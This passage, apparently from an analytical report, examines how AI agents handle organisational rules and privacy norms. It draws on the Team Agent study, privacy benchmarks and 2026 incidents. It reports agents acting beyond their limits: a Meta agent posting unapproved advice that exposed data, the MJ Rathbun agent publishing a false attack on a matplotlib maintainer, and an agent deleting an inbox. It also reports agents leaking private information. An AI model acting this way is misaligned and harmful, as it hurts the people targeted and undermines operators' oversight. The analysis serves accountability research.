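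Writing the guard in code doesn't remove this dependence on interpretation. *VeriGuard* (2025) describes guards that software has formally verified against a written policy. Some of the inputs these guards need come from unstructured text, and the researchers use a language model to supply them. The cancellation guard may apply its insurance rule perfectly, but it will still reach the wrong answer if the model records "my mother has had a fall and I have to stay with her" as a change of plan.

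Zwerdling and colleagues acknowledge that their guards also cannot enforce obligations, since the guards cannot catch an agent that fails to use a tool when the policy requires it. If the airline cancels a flight and the agent wrongly tells the passenger that she can't have a refund, the agent makes no tool call, so no guard runs. The governor programs in electronic institutions had the same limit. *PolicyGuide* is designed to narrow this gap by recording which steps each request still needs, so that it can prompt the agent before the agent proposes a forbidden call.

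The cabin upgrade is difficult for another reason. A guard on cabin changes would approve the upgrade, because every reservation can change cabin. A guard on flight changes would then find an economy ticket and approve the new flight. To refuse, the second guard would need the cabin the customer originally bought, which the policy's description of a reservation record doesn't mention. Someone would have to decide that the original cabin matters and store it.

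*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) gives a name to cases in which every step passes its check but the whole still breaks the policy. It focuses on businesses such as insurance, where several agents handle a request in turn, each with its own checks. One of its four types is the cumulative sum violation. Under the £5,000 purchasing limit from earlier, for example, an agent could pay a plumber's £6,200 invoice in two instalments of £3,100, and a guard that checks one payment at a time would approve both. A guard that added up all payments to the same supplier within a month would catch this, but it would also stop two unrelated small repairs if their total exceeded the limit.

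### A refund rule in a support team

Other researchers have tested agents on the rules of particular organisations besides the airline. Zwerdling and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Zekun Li and others in which agents passed between 31% and 69% of tasks covering five kinds of business. The back-office trial of IBM's CUGA couldn't measure rule-following separately from the quality of the work.

*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes a small test that tries to separate following a rule from guessing it. The agent works in first-line customer support for an institution with its own refund rule. If a customer turns down an extension and asks for the money back, the agent has to offer a credit once before paying. An agent could hardly guess this from general knowledge, so the case tests rule-following better than the τ-bench shop does.

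The researchers test the agent in stages. The prompt only tells the agent to consult the policy, so it must first fetch the text with a tool. It must then follow the policy when the customer presses for a refund, with no guard to block an early payment. In a separate scenario, a guard does block early payments, and the researchers check whether the agent recovers and completes the refund properly. Testing the stages separately lets the company tell whether an agent that paid too soon never read the rule or read it and ignored it.

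In the scenario with the insistent customer, the agents fetched the policy in all 30 trials with each of the three ways of connecting them to their tools. This is reassuring only about the first stage, since an agent can read a rule and still break it. The scoring program uses the recorded tool calls and their results, so it can determine the order of the steps without using another model. It can't determine whether the agent offered credit in a way that a customer would seriously consider, which is presumably what the airline wanted the rule to achieve.

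## Google's Team Agent study of unwritten rules at work

The airline's agents had a written policy, though parts of it were unclear. An agent that joins an office team also has to follow unwritten norms about things like when a draft is ready to show or whether a lively argument needs calming. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied what happened when a language-model agent called Team Agent joined more than 20 teams at a large technology company. They don't name the company, but they all work at Google, and the agent's developers are among them.

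### The agent and the interviews

Team Agent took part in a team's group chat and could work in the team's documents, code, calendars and bug tracker. People could tag it to request, for example, a summary of a discussion they had missed. It could also act without being asked, such as by filing a bug that somebody had mentioned in the chat, scheduling a meeting, or sending a private message about someone's tone. Its developers instructed it to be friendly and sociable, and let it react to messages with emojis.

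Teams had several ways to limit it:

- The agent had its own account, so a team could give it access to a file as it would to a colleague. An administrator chose the default folders, and members could adjust the access.
- It could start private conversations only with people on an allow list.
- Adding the tag #NoAgent to a message, document or bug kept the agent from reading it, much as Wikipedia's "nobots" template keeps bots from editing a page.
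- The agent could not use what people told it privately when it spoke in the group.
- A team could remove it from the chat at any time.

Every member also signed a consent form before the agent joined. These controls determined what the agent could read and whom it could contact, but the agent still had to judge when to speak and what to pass on.

Over five months, the teams and the agent exchanged more than 41,000 conversational turns, over 11,000 of them the agent's responses. In June and July 2026, three of the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams for about 45 minutes each. Eleven were software engineers, and the others were research scientists, programme managers and a product manager. Four interviewees had used the agent for only a week.

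The researchers deliberately interviewed people with both good and bad opinions of the agent, so they can't tell how most users felt. They relied on what people remembered and did not count how many of the 11,000 responses broke a norm. The study is therefore good evidence of the kinds of mistakes such an agent makes, but not of how often it makes them. It also covers a single company whose staff are used to trying new AI, and people elsewhere might be less patient.

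The interviewers had not helped to build the agent. The developers saw only the findings and anonymised quotations, though they reviewed the finished paper and contributed to its technical description. This separation reduces the conflict of interest but does not remove it, because both groups work for the same company. However, the participants evidently felt free to complain.

### Where the agent helped

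One participant had posted a design document in the chat, where later messages soon buried it. A month later, a technical lead asked Team Agent for a good design document. The agent found this one, and the lead approved it. In a channel of 1,500 people, the agent suggested that two people who were dominating the discussion move to a side thread. It proposed a meeting when another exchange had dragged on, and privately warned a participant whose work had drifted from the team's plan. The participant who described these last two cases was pleased with both. Another reported that the agent had found a fault in a way no human would have tried.

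In several of these cases, the agent acted without being asked. Qadri and colleagues found that this freedom led to both its greatest successes and its most damaging mistakes, so removing it would prevent both.

### Mistakes that a written rule might have prevented

Team Agent treated every file in a shared folder as equally current. It cited old or speculative notes in discussions, which one participant described as "overconfidently talking about it like it's the law of the land". It also compared versions of documents and reported the differences as contradictions. One team arrived at work to a batch of notifications about these comments, and several developers lost part of their morning to them.

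A written rule could have prevented some of this. The company could require each document to be labelled, for example as "draft", "current" or "superseded", and forbid the agent to cite anything that was not current. But people would have to update the labels, and colleagues who already know which notes are out of date have little reason to. A limit on comments, such as three a day on each document, would be easier to enforce. It would have saved most of the lost time, but it would not have made the comments more accurate.

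In another team, the agent tagged a vice-president, who belonged to the organisation but did not fix its bugs, in 16 engineering bugs. This was probably the easiest mistake to prevent, because a guard could check each tag against a list of the people who work on that part of the software. Presumably nobody had written such a rule because no human engineer needed it. A company can add the rule after the first complaint, but it would struggle to list in advance everything its staff know not to do.

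The agent also mistook debate for conflict. When colleagues offered different views in the chat, it suggested meeting to discuss them. One participant said that they had been "doing fine discussing right here in the chat". Another pointed out that the suggestion created a social obligation, because two colleagues then had to turn down a meeting with each other that neither wanted.

The rule "Propose a meeting only when somebody asks for one" would have prevented this, but it would also have prevented the suggestion that the other participant welcomed. A rule based on the number of messages would treat both cases the same. Suppose two people exchange 40 messages in one thread, repeating themselves about a date, and 40 in another, where each message adds a new argument. A colleague who reads both threads can see which one needs a meeting, but a message count would not show the difference. The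 company could have the agent suggest a meeting privately to one of the two people, which would make a wrong guess less awkward but no less likely.

The agent's last mistake was reacting when somebody posted in the chat asking for help with a problem. Colleagues took the reaction as a sign that someone was dealing with it. The participant who described this called it a "bystander effect", after the tendency of people in a crowd to leave helping to somebody else, and said of the agent's reaction, "they're not helping me at all".

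A written rule would work fairly well here. The company could forbid the agent to react to a request for help unless it could answer, and require it to say that the question was still open if its answer didn't work. The company could also remove the agent's emojis. Colleagues might still hold back from helping after a confident but wrong answer, so somebody would have to check whether the person who asked had received any help.

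### Contextual integrity and the unfinished poster

One participant was working on a poster and kept the file in the team's folder. When a colleague asked how it was going, the participant said it was looking good and they couldn't wait to show everyone. Team Agent then posted a link to the unfinished file.

The file was already in a shared folder, so the agent had not revealed a secret or got round a permission. Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, explains why sharing the poster was still wrong. According to the theory, information is not simply private or public. Passing it on is appropriate if doing so follows the norms of the setting in which somebody shared it. Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *CI-Work*, a test of office agents, list the theory's five parameters, which apply to the poster as follows:

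| Parameter | Meaning | The poster |
|---|---|---|
| Data subject | The person whom the information concerns | The poster's author |
| Sender | Whoever passes the information on | Team Agent |
| Recipient | Whoever receives it | The team, in its group chat |
| Data type | The kind of information | Unfinished work |
| Transmission principle | The terms on which it may be passed on | The author shows it when it is ready |

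Changing one parameter can make the sharing acceptable. Nobody would have minded if the poster had been finished and the author had told the agent to send it round. The author might also have been happy for the agent to send the draft to a designer who was helping with it. File permissions control who can open a file, but they don't record the author's terms for showing it. A human colleague would have inferred those terms from "can't wait to show you", which implies that the author isn't ready to show it yet.

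The author could have added the #NoAgent tag, but only if they had foreseen the problem. A rule against posting any link without the owner's permission would also have protected the poster, though it might have kept the agent from finding the buried design document. A narrower rule could have handled both cases by letting the agent post a link only if the owner had already posted that file in the same chat. The owner's earlier decision to share would then stand in for the transmission principle. This rule would still fail if the owner had since changed their mind, and a company would be unlikely to think of it before something like the poster incident.

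### The wall between private and group chats

The developers applied a much stricter rule to private conversations, which they excluded entirely from the information the agent could use in the group. This prevented one kind of leak but made the agent less useful. One participant compared the agent with a human programme manager, whom people tell things in private so that the manager can take them into account without repeating them.

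Suppose Priya tells the agent privately that she has hospital appointments on Thursdays. A programme manager who knew this would schedule the project review for Wednesday and give no reason. Team Agent can't use what she said, so it may propose Thursday, and Priya then has to object in front of everybody. This restriction keeps the reason for her absence private, but it also stops the agent from taking her absence into account, as she wanted it to.

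Without the wall, the agent would have to separate the two itself. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 562 invented workplace conversations. In each, an assistant speaks for one employee in a group chat and has notes from that person's earlier private conversations. A good reply uses the employee's constraints without revealing the private reasons for them.

In a comparison where the instructions specified who should not learn the private information, GPT-5.5 revealed it in 26.7% of its group replies and 14.2% of its replies to a single colleague. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates were 23.5% and 9.9%. The researchers chose questions that could draw out private details, so the rates in ordinary chat would probably be lower. Still, the results suggest that Team Agent's developers had good reason to be cautious.

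Similar problems arose between groups when some teams used a single Team Agent, with one shared memory, in several chats. One participant feared that information it picked up in a group of 20 people would reach a channel of 1,500. Another wanted it to have access to what the team's leaders discussed in their own chat but to use discretion about repeating it. Participants did not trust it to do so, and some moved sensitive discussions about hiring to places where the agent could not read them.

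This discretion would be hard to write down as a rule. One participant observed that even engineers sometimes couldn't tell which information to share widely and which to keep within the team.

### A test of shared office agents

In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) measured how well eight language models handle information when a team shares a system of agents. They wrote 265 scenarios about decisions such as assigning work and scheduling events. Each fact in a scenario has one label for whether the task requires it and another for which team members may know it. For example, an agent that schedules a meeting needs to know that an employee is busy from 10 to 11, but not that she is at a medical appointment.

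In one version, a single agent had all the facts. In another, each person had a separate agent, and the agents had to ask each other for information. All the agents had strong instructions to protect privacy. The table gives results for four of the models. Some facts were unsuitable for the task, and "Improper facts" is the share of these that the agents used or passed on.

| Model | Single agent: improper facts | Single agent: tasks correct | Separate agents: improper facts | Separate agents: tasks correct |
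|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.3% | 76.3% | 11.9% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.8% | 73.7% | 9.2% | 59.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.3% | 83.3% | 11.4% | 71.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.1% | 70.4% | 10.4% | 58.9% |

Separate agents shared fewer facts improperly but completed fewer tasks correctly, partly because they often failed to get facts they needed. Each scenario could be solved without improper disclosure, so the models could in principle have done well on both measures.

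These rates probably overstate what a colleague would see. Gupta and colleagues ran each scenario three times and counted a fact as improperly used if it appeared in any run. They also checked the agent's summary of what it had gathered, not its final answer. The scenarios are invented, and the people in them behave more predictably than people do in a real chat.

As a single agent, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never included personal facts unrelated to the task (0.2%). But it included 35.7% of the private details attached to facts it needed, such as the medical reason for an absence, and 42.9% of the facts that looked relevant but should not have affected the decision. Team Agent made a similar mistake with the poster, treating the link as permissible because it was relevant to the conversation.

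The results also support the participants' worry about shared memory. When separate agents using GPT-5.6 Sol had both shared and private memories, 35.6% to 50.0% of the facts that a team member was not supposed to know reached that person's agent, depending on how strict the privacy instructions were. Without any memory, 14.9% to 28.0% did.

Human reviewers accepted the benchmark's labels for who may know a fact in only 80.6% of cases, so some of the models' apparent mistakes may be judgments on which reasonable colleagues would differ.

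General written instructions can reduce such leaks, but the evidence on how much is mixed. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested agents that work across a user's calendar, messages and other applications. In one case, an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 had to send a colleague the remaining items on a to-do list as a status update. It sent all 12, including those about the plumber, the vet and the dry-cleaner.

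Goel and Gurevych then required agents to name the recipient and the norms suited to that recipient before writing anything. Across three models, the share of attempts that leaked something fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the agents included more of the information the tasks required. But when Fu and colleagues gave GPT-5 a similar instruction, the share of cases with a leak fell only from 27.8% to 22.1%, and the agent left out more of what the recipient needed. The two tests used different models and scenarios, and neither instruction came close to stopping the leaks.

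### Meta's staff and the Muse agent

In November 2026, employees at Meta had a similar dispute over what an agent's permissions allowed. The agent was Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched that September and tests on its own staff. *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026), a Fortune report, describes an employee whose personal phone showed a reminder from Muse to answer her sister, who had written on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. The employee wrote that she had not given Muse access to other apps and called the reminder "an extreme privacy violation". Another employee, who used Muse to check the weather and tides for fishing, received two bank balances in the middle of a chat.

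The Signal reminder reflected real access to messages. The Straits Times' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* carries the Reuters investigation behind Fortune's report. Reuters ran tests with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. On an Android phone, Muse read Signal messages through its permission to see notifications. On an Apple laptop, it used screenshots and tools meant for people with disabilities. An iPhone blocked the same requests. Meta replied that users have to grant these permissions, but an employee had found that Muse had access to Android notifications by default.

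The source of the bank balances is less clear. A member of Meta's AI team said the model had made such messages up, and blamed built-in prompts designed to engage users between sessions. Ma reports this as confirmed, but according to The Straits Times, Reuters could not establish whether the figures were invented or belonged to someone else. An invented balance would reveal nothing about anyone's account, but the employee could not tell whether the figures were invented and feared he was seeing another person's money.

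Contextual integrity helps explain why the employee objected to the Signal reminder. The reminder went to her, and she had already received her sister's message, so no other person learned anything from it. But Muse had now received the message too. The sisters were using a service designed so that only they could read what they wrote to each other. One of them had given a permission during set-up, perhaps without noticing, but that did not change the terms on which the other was writing.

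A written rule such as "Read only from apps that the user has connected" would have prevented this, because it leaves little to judgement and software can enforce it. Apple moved in that direction the same week by restricting the tools that Muse had used on its laptops and adding permissions specifically for agents. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, wanted all apps to have a standard way to mark themselves as off limits to agents, rather like a #NoAgent tag for a whole app.

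### Disagreement about the agent's manners

Team Agent's users often disagreed about how it should behave, whereas the employees who complained in the Muse case wanted much the same thing. Some disliked Team Agent's emojis and praise, and one compared it unfavourably with a human assistant, who would keep a professional distance. Another user, whose team had given it a name and female pronouns, trusted it more because it was sociable.

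Participants were also divided over whether the agent should comment on people's behaviour. An engineering lead once told the agent to "stop talking" in a team-wide channel, and it replied privately that it would prefer to receive such feedback in private. The participant who reported this was impressed, but another was alarmed when the agent privately objected to a colleague's sarcastic joke, which it had taken literally. One participant thought only managers should give such feedback. A participant who was a manager thought an agent might usefully point out a manager's bad behaviour when nobody else dared to.

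These private messages made some people feel watched. One participant felt the need to be "super positive all the time", and another thought their team might be using its chat less. As with Electric Elves, whose users began arriving early for meetings, the agent seems to have changed the norms it was supposed to follow. Qadri and colleagues did not measure whether people wrote less or became less frank.

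### Four untested proposals

Qadri and colleagues propose, but have not tested, several changes to how companies introduce such agents, including a clear statement of who is responsible for an agent's actions.

One proposal is a code of conduct for agents. A participant suggested combining company-wide rules with rules that each team could set for itself. The code would suit matters on which a team already agrees, such as whether the agent may send private messages. It would help less when team members want different things, or when a rule such as "Respect the mood of the conversation" requires judgement the agent lacks.

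A team also needs to know whether the agent has adopted its rules. One participant told Team Agent to respond less often, and it agreed, but the participant could not tell where in its memory it had stored the change. Liu and Dix's mail agent would have shown the user a readable rule to approve.

A second proposal is to grant the agent autonomy in steps. Participants compared this with giving a new employee easy tasks first, and one complained that Team Agent "hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space". One team already limited the agent to low-risk tasks in an internal chat, where members could correct its mistakes.

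The comparison with a new employee is weaker than it looks, because an agent's success at one task is less reliable evidence of its ability at others than a person's would be. A participant noted that an agent can be excellent at finding software faults and still "get all the social norms wrong". A company would therefore do better to extend the agent's freedom one type of task at a time, as Wikipedia does with its bots.

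Short trials can also miss rare mistakes. Suppose a team lets an agent work unsupervised after 20 tasks without a serious mistake. An agent that makes a serious mistake in one task in 100, on average, has an 82% chance of passing. The team would need to run a longer trial or keep supervising the tasks where a single mistake could do real damage.

The third proposal is that teams should decide for themselves whether to adopt an agent, instead of having management impose one. The interviews support this to some extent, since people who felt they had chosen the agent were more forgiving of its mistakes. But they may have felt that way because they already liked such technology. Formal consent was also not enough. Everybody had signed a form, but one participant felt that the agent had been "thrust upon us", and another did not remember anyone on the team agreeing to receive private messages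 from it. A team would probably have to discuss the settings and review them after a few weeks of use.

The fourth proposal is to change office software so that people can see which actions an agent took and reverse them together. Current software is designed for changes made by people who can explain them, so a long series of edits by an agent is hard to find and undo. A rollback button would have let the team delete all the mistaken comments from its documents at once. But the developers would still have been interrupted that morning, and anyone who had opened the link to the poster would still have seen it unfinished.

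## Two agents that broke a group's rules, at Meta and matplotlib

Team Agent's mistakes mostly wasted people's time and caused some embarrassment. In February and March 2026, two other agents did more damage by posting text that, as far as anyone can tell, no person had approved. One gave bad advice on an internal Meta forum, which led to employees gaining access to data they should not have seen. The other published an attack on a volunteer who had turned down its code for matplotlib, a Python charting library. Meta could identify the engineer using its agent, but nobody at matplotlib knew who ran the other one.

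### A wrong answer on Meta's forum

In March 2026, a Meta employee asked a technical question on an internal forum. An engineer gave the question to an in-house agent to analyse, and the agent posted an answer on the forum. A colleague followed the advice, which was wrong, and employees could then see company and user data they were not authorised to see. The exposure lasted almost two hours according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), and over two hours according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta rated the incident "SEV1", its second-highest severity level.

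Reports differ on whose permission was missing. The Information, which broke the story using internal messages and an incident report, wrote that the agent posted without approval from "the employee", which could mean the engineer or the colleague who had asked the question. NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data* says the engineer had not given permission. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* says only "without any authorization", which could also refer to a company rule.

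The missing permission was most likely the engineer's, because The Verge reports that the agent was supposed to show its answer only to the person who had requested it. It isn't clear whether the engineer planned to post the answer afterwards. None of these reports mentions a rule on whether agents could post in the forum. The answer carried a footer identifying it as automated, so Meta probably expected some agents to post there.

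Tracy Clayton, a Meta spokesperson, told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled". She said the agent had only answered a question, and the employee talking to it knew it was a bot, as the footer and the employee's own reply showed. In her view, the engineer who acted on the answer could have prevented the incident by having "known better" or making other checks.

A person could have posted the same wrong answer, though The Verge points out that they might have tested it first. Clayton's statement doesn't explain why one employee's mistake could expose so much data. According to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, Meta's internal report listed other causes, which nobody has made public. Engadget also cites a source who knew of no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

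Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, told ITPro that limits on the agent's access to data would not have helped, because a human made the harmful change. He said the agent needed only someone to trust its output.

### A rejected contribution to matplotlib

Anyone can propose a change to matplotlib's code through GitHub, a website that hosts software projects. Volunteers called maintainers decide whether to accept each change. Because reviewing takes their time, matplotlib requires a human to be involved in every new contribution.

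In early February 2026, the matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh described a small speed improvement and labelled it a "good first issue", meaning a task for newcomers. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, that writing up and measuring the improvement took him longer than making it would have. The project sets such tasks aside so that new programmers can learn how to contribute.

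An account belonging to "MJ Rathbun" submitted code for the task. Its website identified it as an agent running on OpenClaw, the software behind TomWikiAssist. Shambaugh closed the submission on 11 February. Mossdorf quotes his reason in *WTF*: "this issue is intended for human contributors".

Soon afterwards, the account replied with a link to a blog post called "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". Willison (2026) quotes the reply in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a short commentary that takes its title from Shambaugh's own piece: "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." The 1,100-word blog post included false statements. It called Shambaugh obsessed with performance and complained that he had rejected a 36% speed improvement although matplotlib had accepted a 25% improvement from him.

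A day later, a second post under the agent's name admitted that the first had "crossed a line" and promised to read projects' guidelines more carefully. The account went on submitting code to other projects.

The complaint that code should be judged on its merits would be stronger if the task had existed only to obtain the code. Shambaugh answers that the task was also meant to teach someone, and that teaching is wasted on an agent that will not join the community. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile and too machine-dependent to accept from anyone.

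Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its post. He didn't count them, but his impression suggests the attack did some harm to his reputation even though the agent had disavowed its tone.

### What the operator did and did not do

Six days after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. According to the statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator had set up the agent as "a kind of social experiment" to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The operator told it to write a blog and manage its own correspondence, and usually answered its questions with messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". When the agent reported that people were criticising its post, the operator replied, "you should act more professional".

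The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. One clause of the denial reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". Judging by the surrounding sentences, the operator probably left out the word "not", but outsiders cannot check because the operator published no record of the messages.

The operator published the agent's personality file, which OpenClaw calls a "soul" document, a page of ordinary English that the agent reads at the start of each session and is allowed to rewrite. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down" for when it was right. The operator did not know when that instruction had entered the file, so the agent may have added it.

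Shambaugh considers three explanations and gives his own odds for each:

- The agent wrote and published the attack without instructions (75%). The account worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the post eight hours into that stretch. The research and writing also happened faster than a person could have managed by hand.
- The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it (20%). The operator could have sent a message at any time during those 59 hours, and waited six days to come forward.
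- A person wrote it while pretending to be an agent, or prompted a chatbot to write it (5%). Some people do pose as bots online.

These odds are one person's judgement. The activity record is much stronger evidence against the third explanation than against the second. Willison also thought an OpenClaw agent might do this by itself, but that its owner could easily have prompted it to. Even if the first explanation is right, the operator chose to let the agent publish without review and left it running after the attack.

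### Norms that one party owes to another

Liu and Dix's format records who has an obligation, but not to whom they owe it. Singh adds this in *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems*. He developed his account for the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a 30-year, $400 million project in which scientists and institutions share sensors, underwater vehicles and data. Most have no authority over one another, so they need rules they can enforce as equals.

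A norm in Singh's scheme has five parts:

*norm*(subject, object, context, antecedent, consequent)

The subject is the party whose conduct the norm concerns, and the object is the party on the other side of the relationship. The context is the organisation within which the norm holds, and to which the object can complain. The antecedent is a condition, and the consequent is what the subject may, must or must not bring about when that condition holds. For example, a researcher who borrows an instrument might have this commitment:

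*C*(borrower, owner, the project, the owner asks for the instrument, the borrower returns it within an hour)

Singh uses the same form for five types of norm:

- In a commitment, the subject promises the object to bring about the consequent.
- In an authorisation, the object permits the subject to do so.
- In a prohibition, the object forbids it.
- In a sanction, the object will punish the subject if the condition holds, for instance because the subject has broken another norm.
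- In a power, much as in Hohfeld's scheme, the object lets the subject change the norms between people, such as by admitting a new member.

The first three types differ in which combination of condition and action breaks them:

| Does the condition hold? | Does the action happen? | Commitment | Authorisation | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| No | Yes | Satisfied | Broken | Not tested |
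| Yes | No | Broken | Not tested | Satisfied |
| Yes | Yes | Satisfied | Satisfied | Broken |

Singh also distinguishes having a power from having permission to use it. In one of his examples, a system administrator can admit people to a project by creating accounts, but needs approval from the membership department first. If she creates an account without approval, the new member is still admitted, though the project may later revoke the account and punish her. Similarly, Meta's agent could show an answer to every reader of the thread but did not have permission to.

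The parties to these norms are the agents' principals. *The Uses of Norms*, by Singh, Arrott and colleagues, gives each principal a unique identity, so a colleague with a complaint about an agent can take it to the principal. This fits Liu and Dix's view that users remain liable for what they delegate.

Singh did not analyse either of the 2026 cases, but his scheme can set out who owed what to whom:

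| Subject | Object | Context | Norm | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer using the agent | Colleague who asked | Meta | Commitment to check advice before posting it | The agent posted wrong advice that nobody had checked |
| Employee who followed the advice | Meta | Meta | Commitment to check a risky change before making it | The change exposed data |
| Meta | Its users | Meta's services | Prohibition on showing their data to unauthorised staff | Staff had access for about two hours |
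| The agent's operator | matplotlib's maintainers | matplotlib | Authorisation to submit code if a human is involved | The agent submitted code, apparently alone |
| The agent's operator | Shambaugh | GitHub | Prohibition on publishing false attacks | The agent published one |

No report quotes a written Meta rule for the first two rows, so they list reasonable expectations among colleagues. The last row is based on the assumption that GitHub, which hosted both matplotlib's code and the agent's website, would treat such an attack as a breach.

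The table does not include the permission that the reports disagree about. Singh requires the subject and object to be different parties, and the agent only represents the engineer, so the engineer's instructions to it are an internal matter. The colleague needed sound advice. If the engineer had glanced at the answer and pressed "post", no permission would have been missing, but the data would still have been exposed.

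For matplotlib, the more relevant part of Singh's account is that he expects an organisation to use regimentation inside its own system and enforcement for what members do elsewhere. Only maintainers could add the submitted code to matplotlib, so Shambaugh stopped it from inside the system by closing the submission. The maintainers had no way to remove the blog post, which was outside the system. Singh and colleagues suggest taking such a breach to the nearest organisation that covers both parties, which here was GitHub.

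### Sanctions when nobody can be found

In Singh's ocean project, a member who breaks a rule might have to replace an instrument or publish a retraction, but only "if identified and found culpable". For six days, nobody could identify MJ Rathbun's operator. A project could block the account, but the operator could easily replace it, as with TomWikiAssist.

Suppose that supervising an agent costs its operator £50 worth of time each month, and that an unsupervised agent publishes something harmful in one month out of five. The penalty is £1,000. If victims can identify the operator in one case out of ten, the expected penalty for not supervising is 0.2 × 0.1 × £1,000 = £20 a month, which is less than the cost of supervision. If they can identify the operator half the time, the expected penalty rises to £100. These figures are invented, but they show why a large fine may deter very few anonymous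 operators.

The agent itself had no job or money to lose. Public criticism seemed to affect what it wrote, since the apology appeared after people objected. But an OpenClaw agent starts each session with no memory except its files. The criticism can influence later sessions only if the agent or its operator records it in those files, and anyone can copy the original files to a new machine and start again.

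In a comment under the agent's name, the account argued that an operator has fewer ways to correct an agent than an employer has to correct an employee. An employer can warn or dismiss someone, whereas the operator can supposedly only add a note to the prompt. Shambaugh quotes the comment but thinks it is too confused to rely on. It also leaves out the most obvious remedy, switching the agent off. Shambaugh eventually asked the operator to do that, and the account stopped being active on GitHub.

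Press coverage of the dispute shows how a sanction can work when people know whom to blame. The news site Ars Technica published an article containing quotations that an AI system had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. The site withdrew the article and admitted what had happened, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh cites this as accountability working properly. The reporter and the site depend on readers' trust, so public criticism gave them a strong reason to correct the mistake.

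### Tracing an agent to its operator

Shambaugh wants rules that make operators liable for their agents and let people trace an agent to its owner, with platforms required to enforce them. A platform could do this without publishing anyone's name by verifying an operator's contact details when the account opens, showing other users only a pseudonym, and passing on complaints.

Shambaugh used a simpler check when he asked the operator to get in touch. Anyone claiming to run the agent had to send him a unique code and then post the same code from one of the agent's accounts. A matching code proves that someone controls an account, which is enough to ask them to stop the agent. It does not reveal who they are, so it would not help somebody who wanted to sue.

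GitHub could also take on a duty as the platform. In Singh's scheme, an organisation can promise to compensate one member if another breaks a commitment. Similarly, GitHub might promise to hide an agent's post about a named person if the agent's operator did not answer a complaint within two days. But GitHub would have to decide which complaints were fair, and people could use the procedure to silence accurate criticism.

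Registration would work mainly on careless people rather than malicious ones. Someone who wants to harass others can register under a false name or run a freely available model on a home computer. MJ Rathbun's operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

A separate identity for the agent helps in a different way, by telling people that they are dealing with an agent. MJ Rathbun had its own accounts and a website that described it as an agent, so Shambaugh could apply the rule for human contributors. But the separate accounts, which kept the agent away from the operator's personal data, also hid the operator. An agent's identity also needs to be linked to a person if it is to help with accountability.

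At Meta, the mistake happened even though a footer clearly labelled the answer as coming from a bot. The employee knew this but could not tell from it whether the advice was sound. The footer would have been more useful if it had also indicated whether the engineer had checked the answer.

### Records that would settle the doubts

Shambaugh reconstructed the 59 hours from GitHub's public records, with help from a reader, Robert Lehmann. The record establishes when the account acted, but most of the doubts are about what happened on the operator's computer:

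| Question | What the public record shows | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| When did the agent publish the attack? | Eight hours into the 59-hour stretch | No further record needed |
| Did the operator order it? | Nothing | The messages between operator and agent, with their times |
| Who wrote "Don't stand down"? | Nothing | Dated versions of the personality file |
| Which model wrote the post? | Nothing | Logs from the companies that supplied the models |

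A log that only the operator holds is weak evidence, because the operator can edit it before publishing. A log held by the platform or the model's supplier would be harder to fake, but it would also give a company a detailed record of what its customers do. Meta did not have to choose between these, because it owned the agent and the forum and employed everyone involved, so it could write an incident report within days.

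People usually read such records only after the harm has happened, so the records are most useful alongside a check that runs before the agent posts.

### Approval before posting

Other open-source projects have rules like matplotlib's. The *AI Policy* of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, forbids agents from submitting code autonomously and requires a person to check and submit it. The *Generative AI Contributions Policy* of The Carpentries, which teaches coding and data skills, bars contributions by agents because nobody reviews them after the initial prompt. It also gives maintainers a standard reply for requesting changes, clarification or human review, so they don't have to argue with each contributor.

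These rules make the person who benefits from the agent's work responsible for approval, so the maintainers do not have to do all the checking. But a project usually can't tell whether that person read the code or just clicked a button. MJ Rathbun's operator had told the agent not to ask, so if the operator could switch off an approval step, it would probably have been off.

The software also has to enforce the approval step. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a safety and alignment director at Meta, reported that her OpenClaw agent had deleted her inbox even though she had told it to confirm with her first. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was told to post its results only to a workplace chat but published them because a public project's rules called for it. A software guard that held each message until a person released it would not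 depend on how the model prioritised such instructions.

At Meta, such a guard would have returned the draft to the engineer. It would have prevented the incident only if the engineer had noticed the error or decided not to share the answer. Having someone test technical advice on a system without real data would be a better check. For an agent like MJ Rathbun, the operator could require approval only for posts that name a person. The agent could then still fix bugs overnight, but an attack on a maintainer would wait until the operator had read it.

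### Whether naming a person only assigns blame

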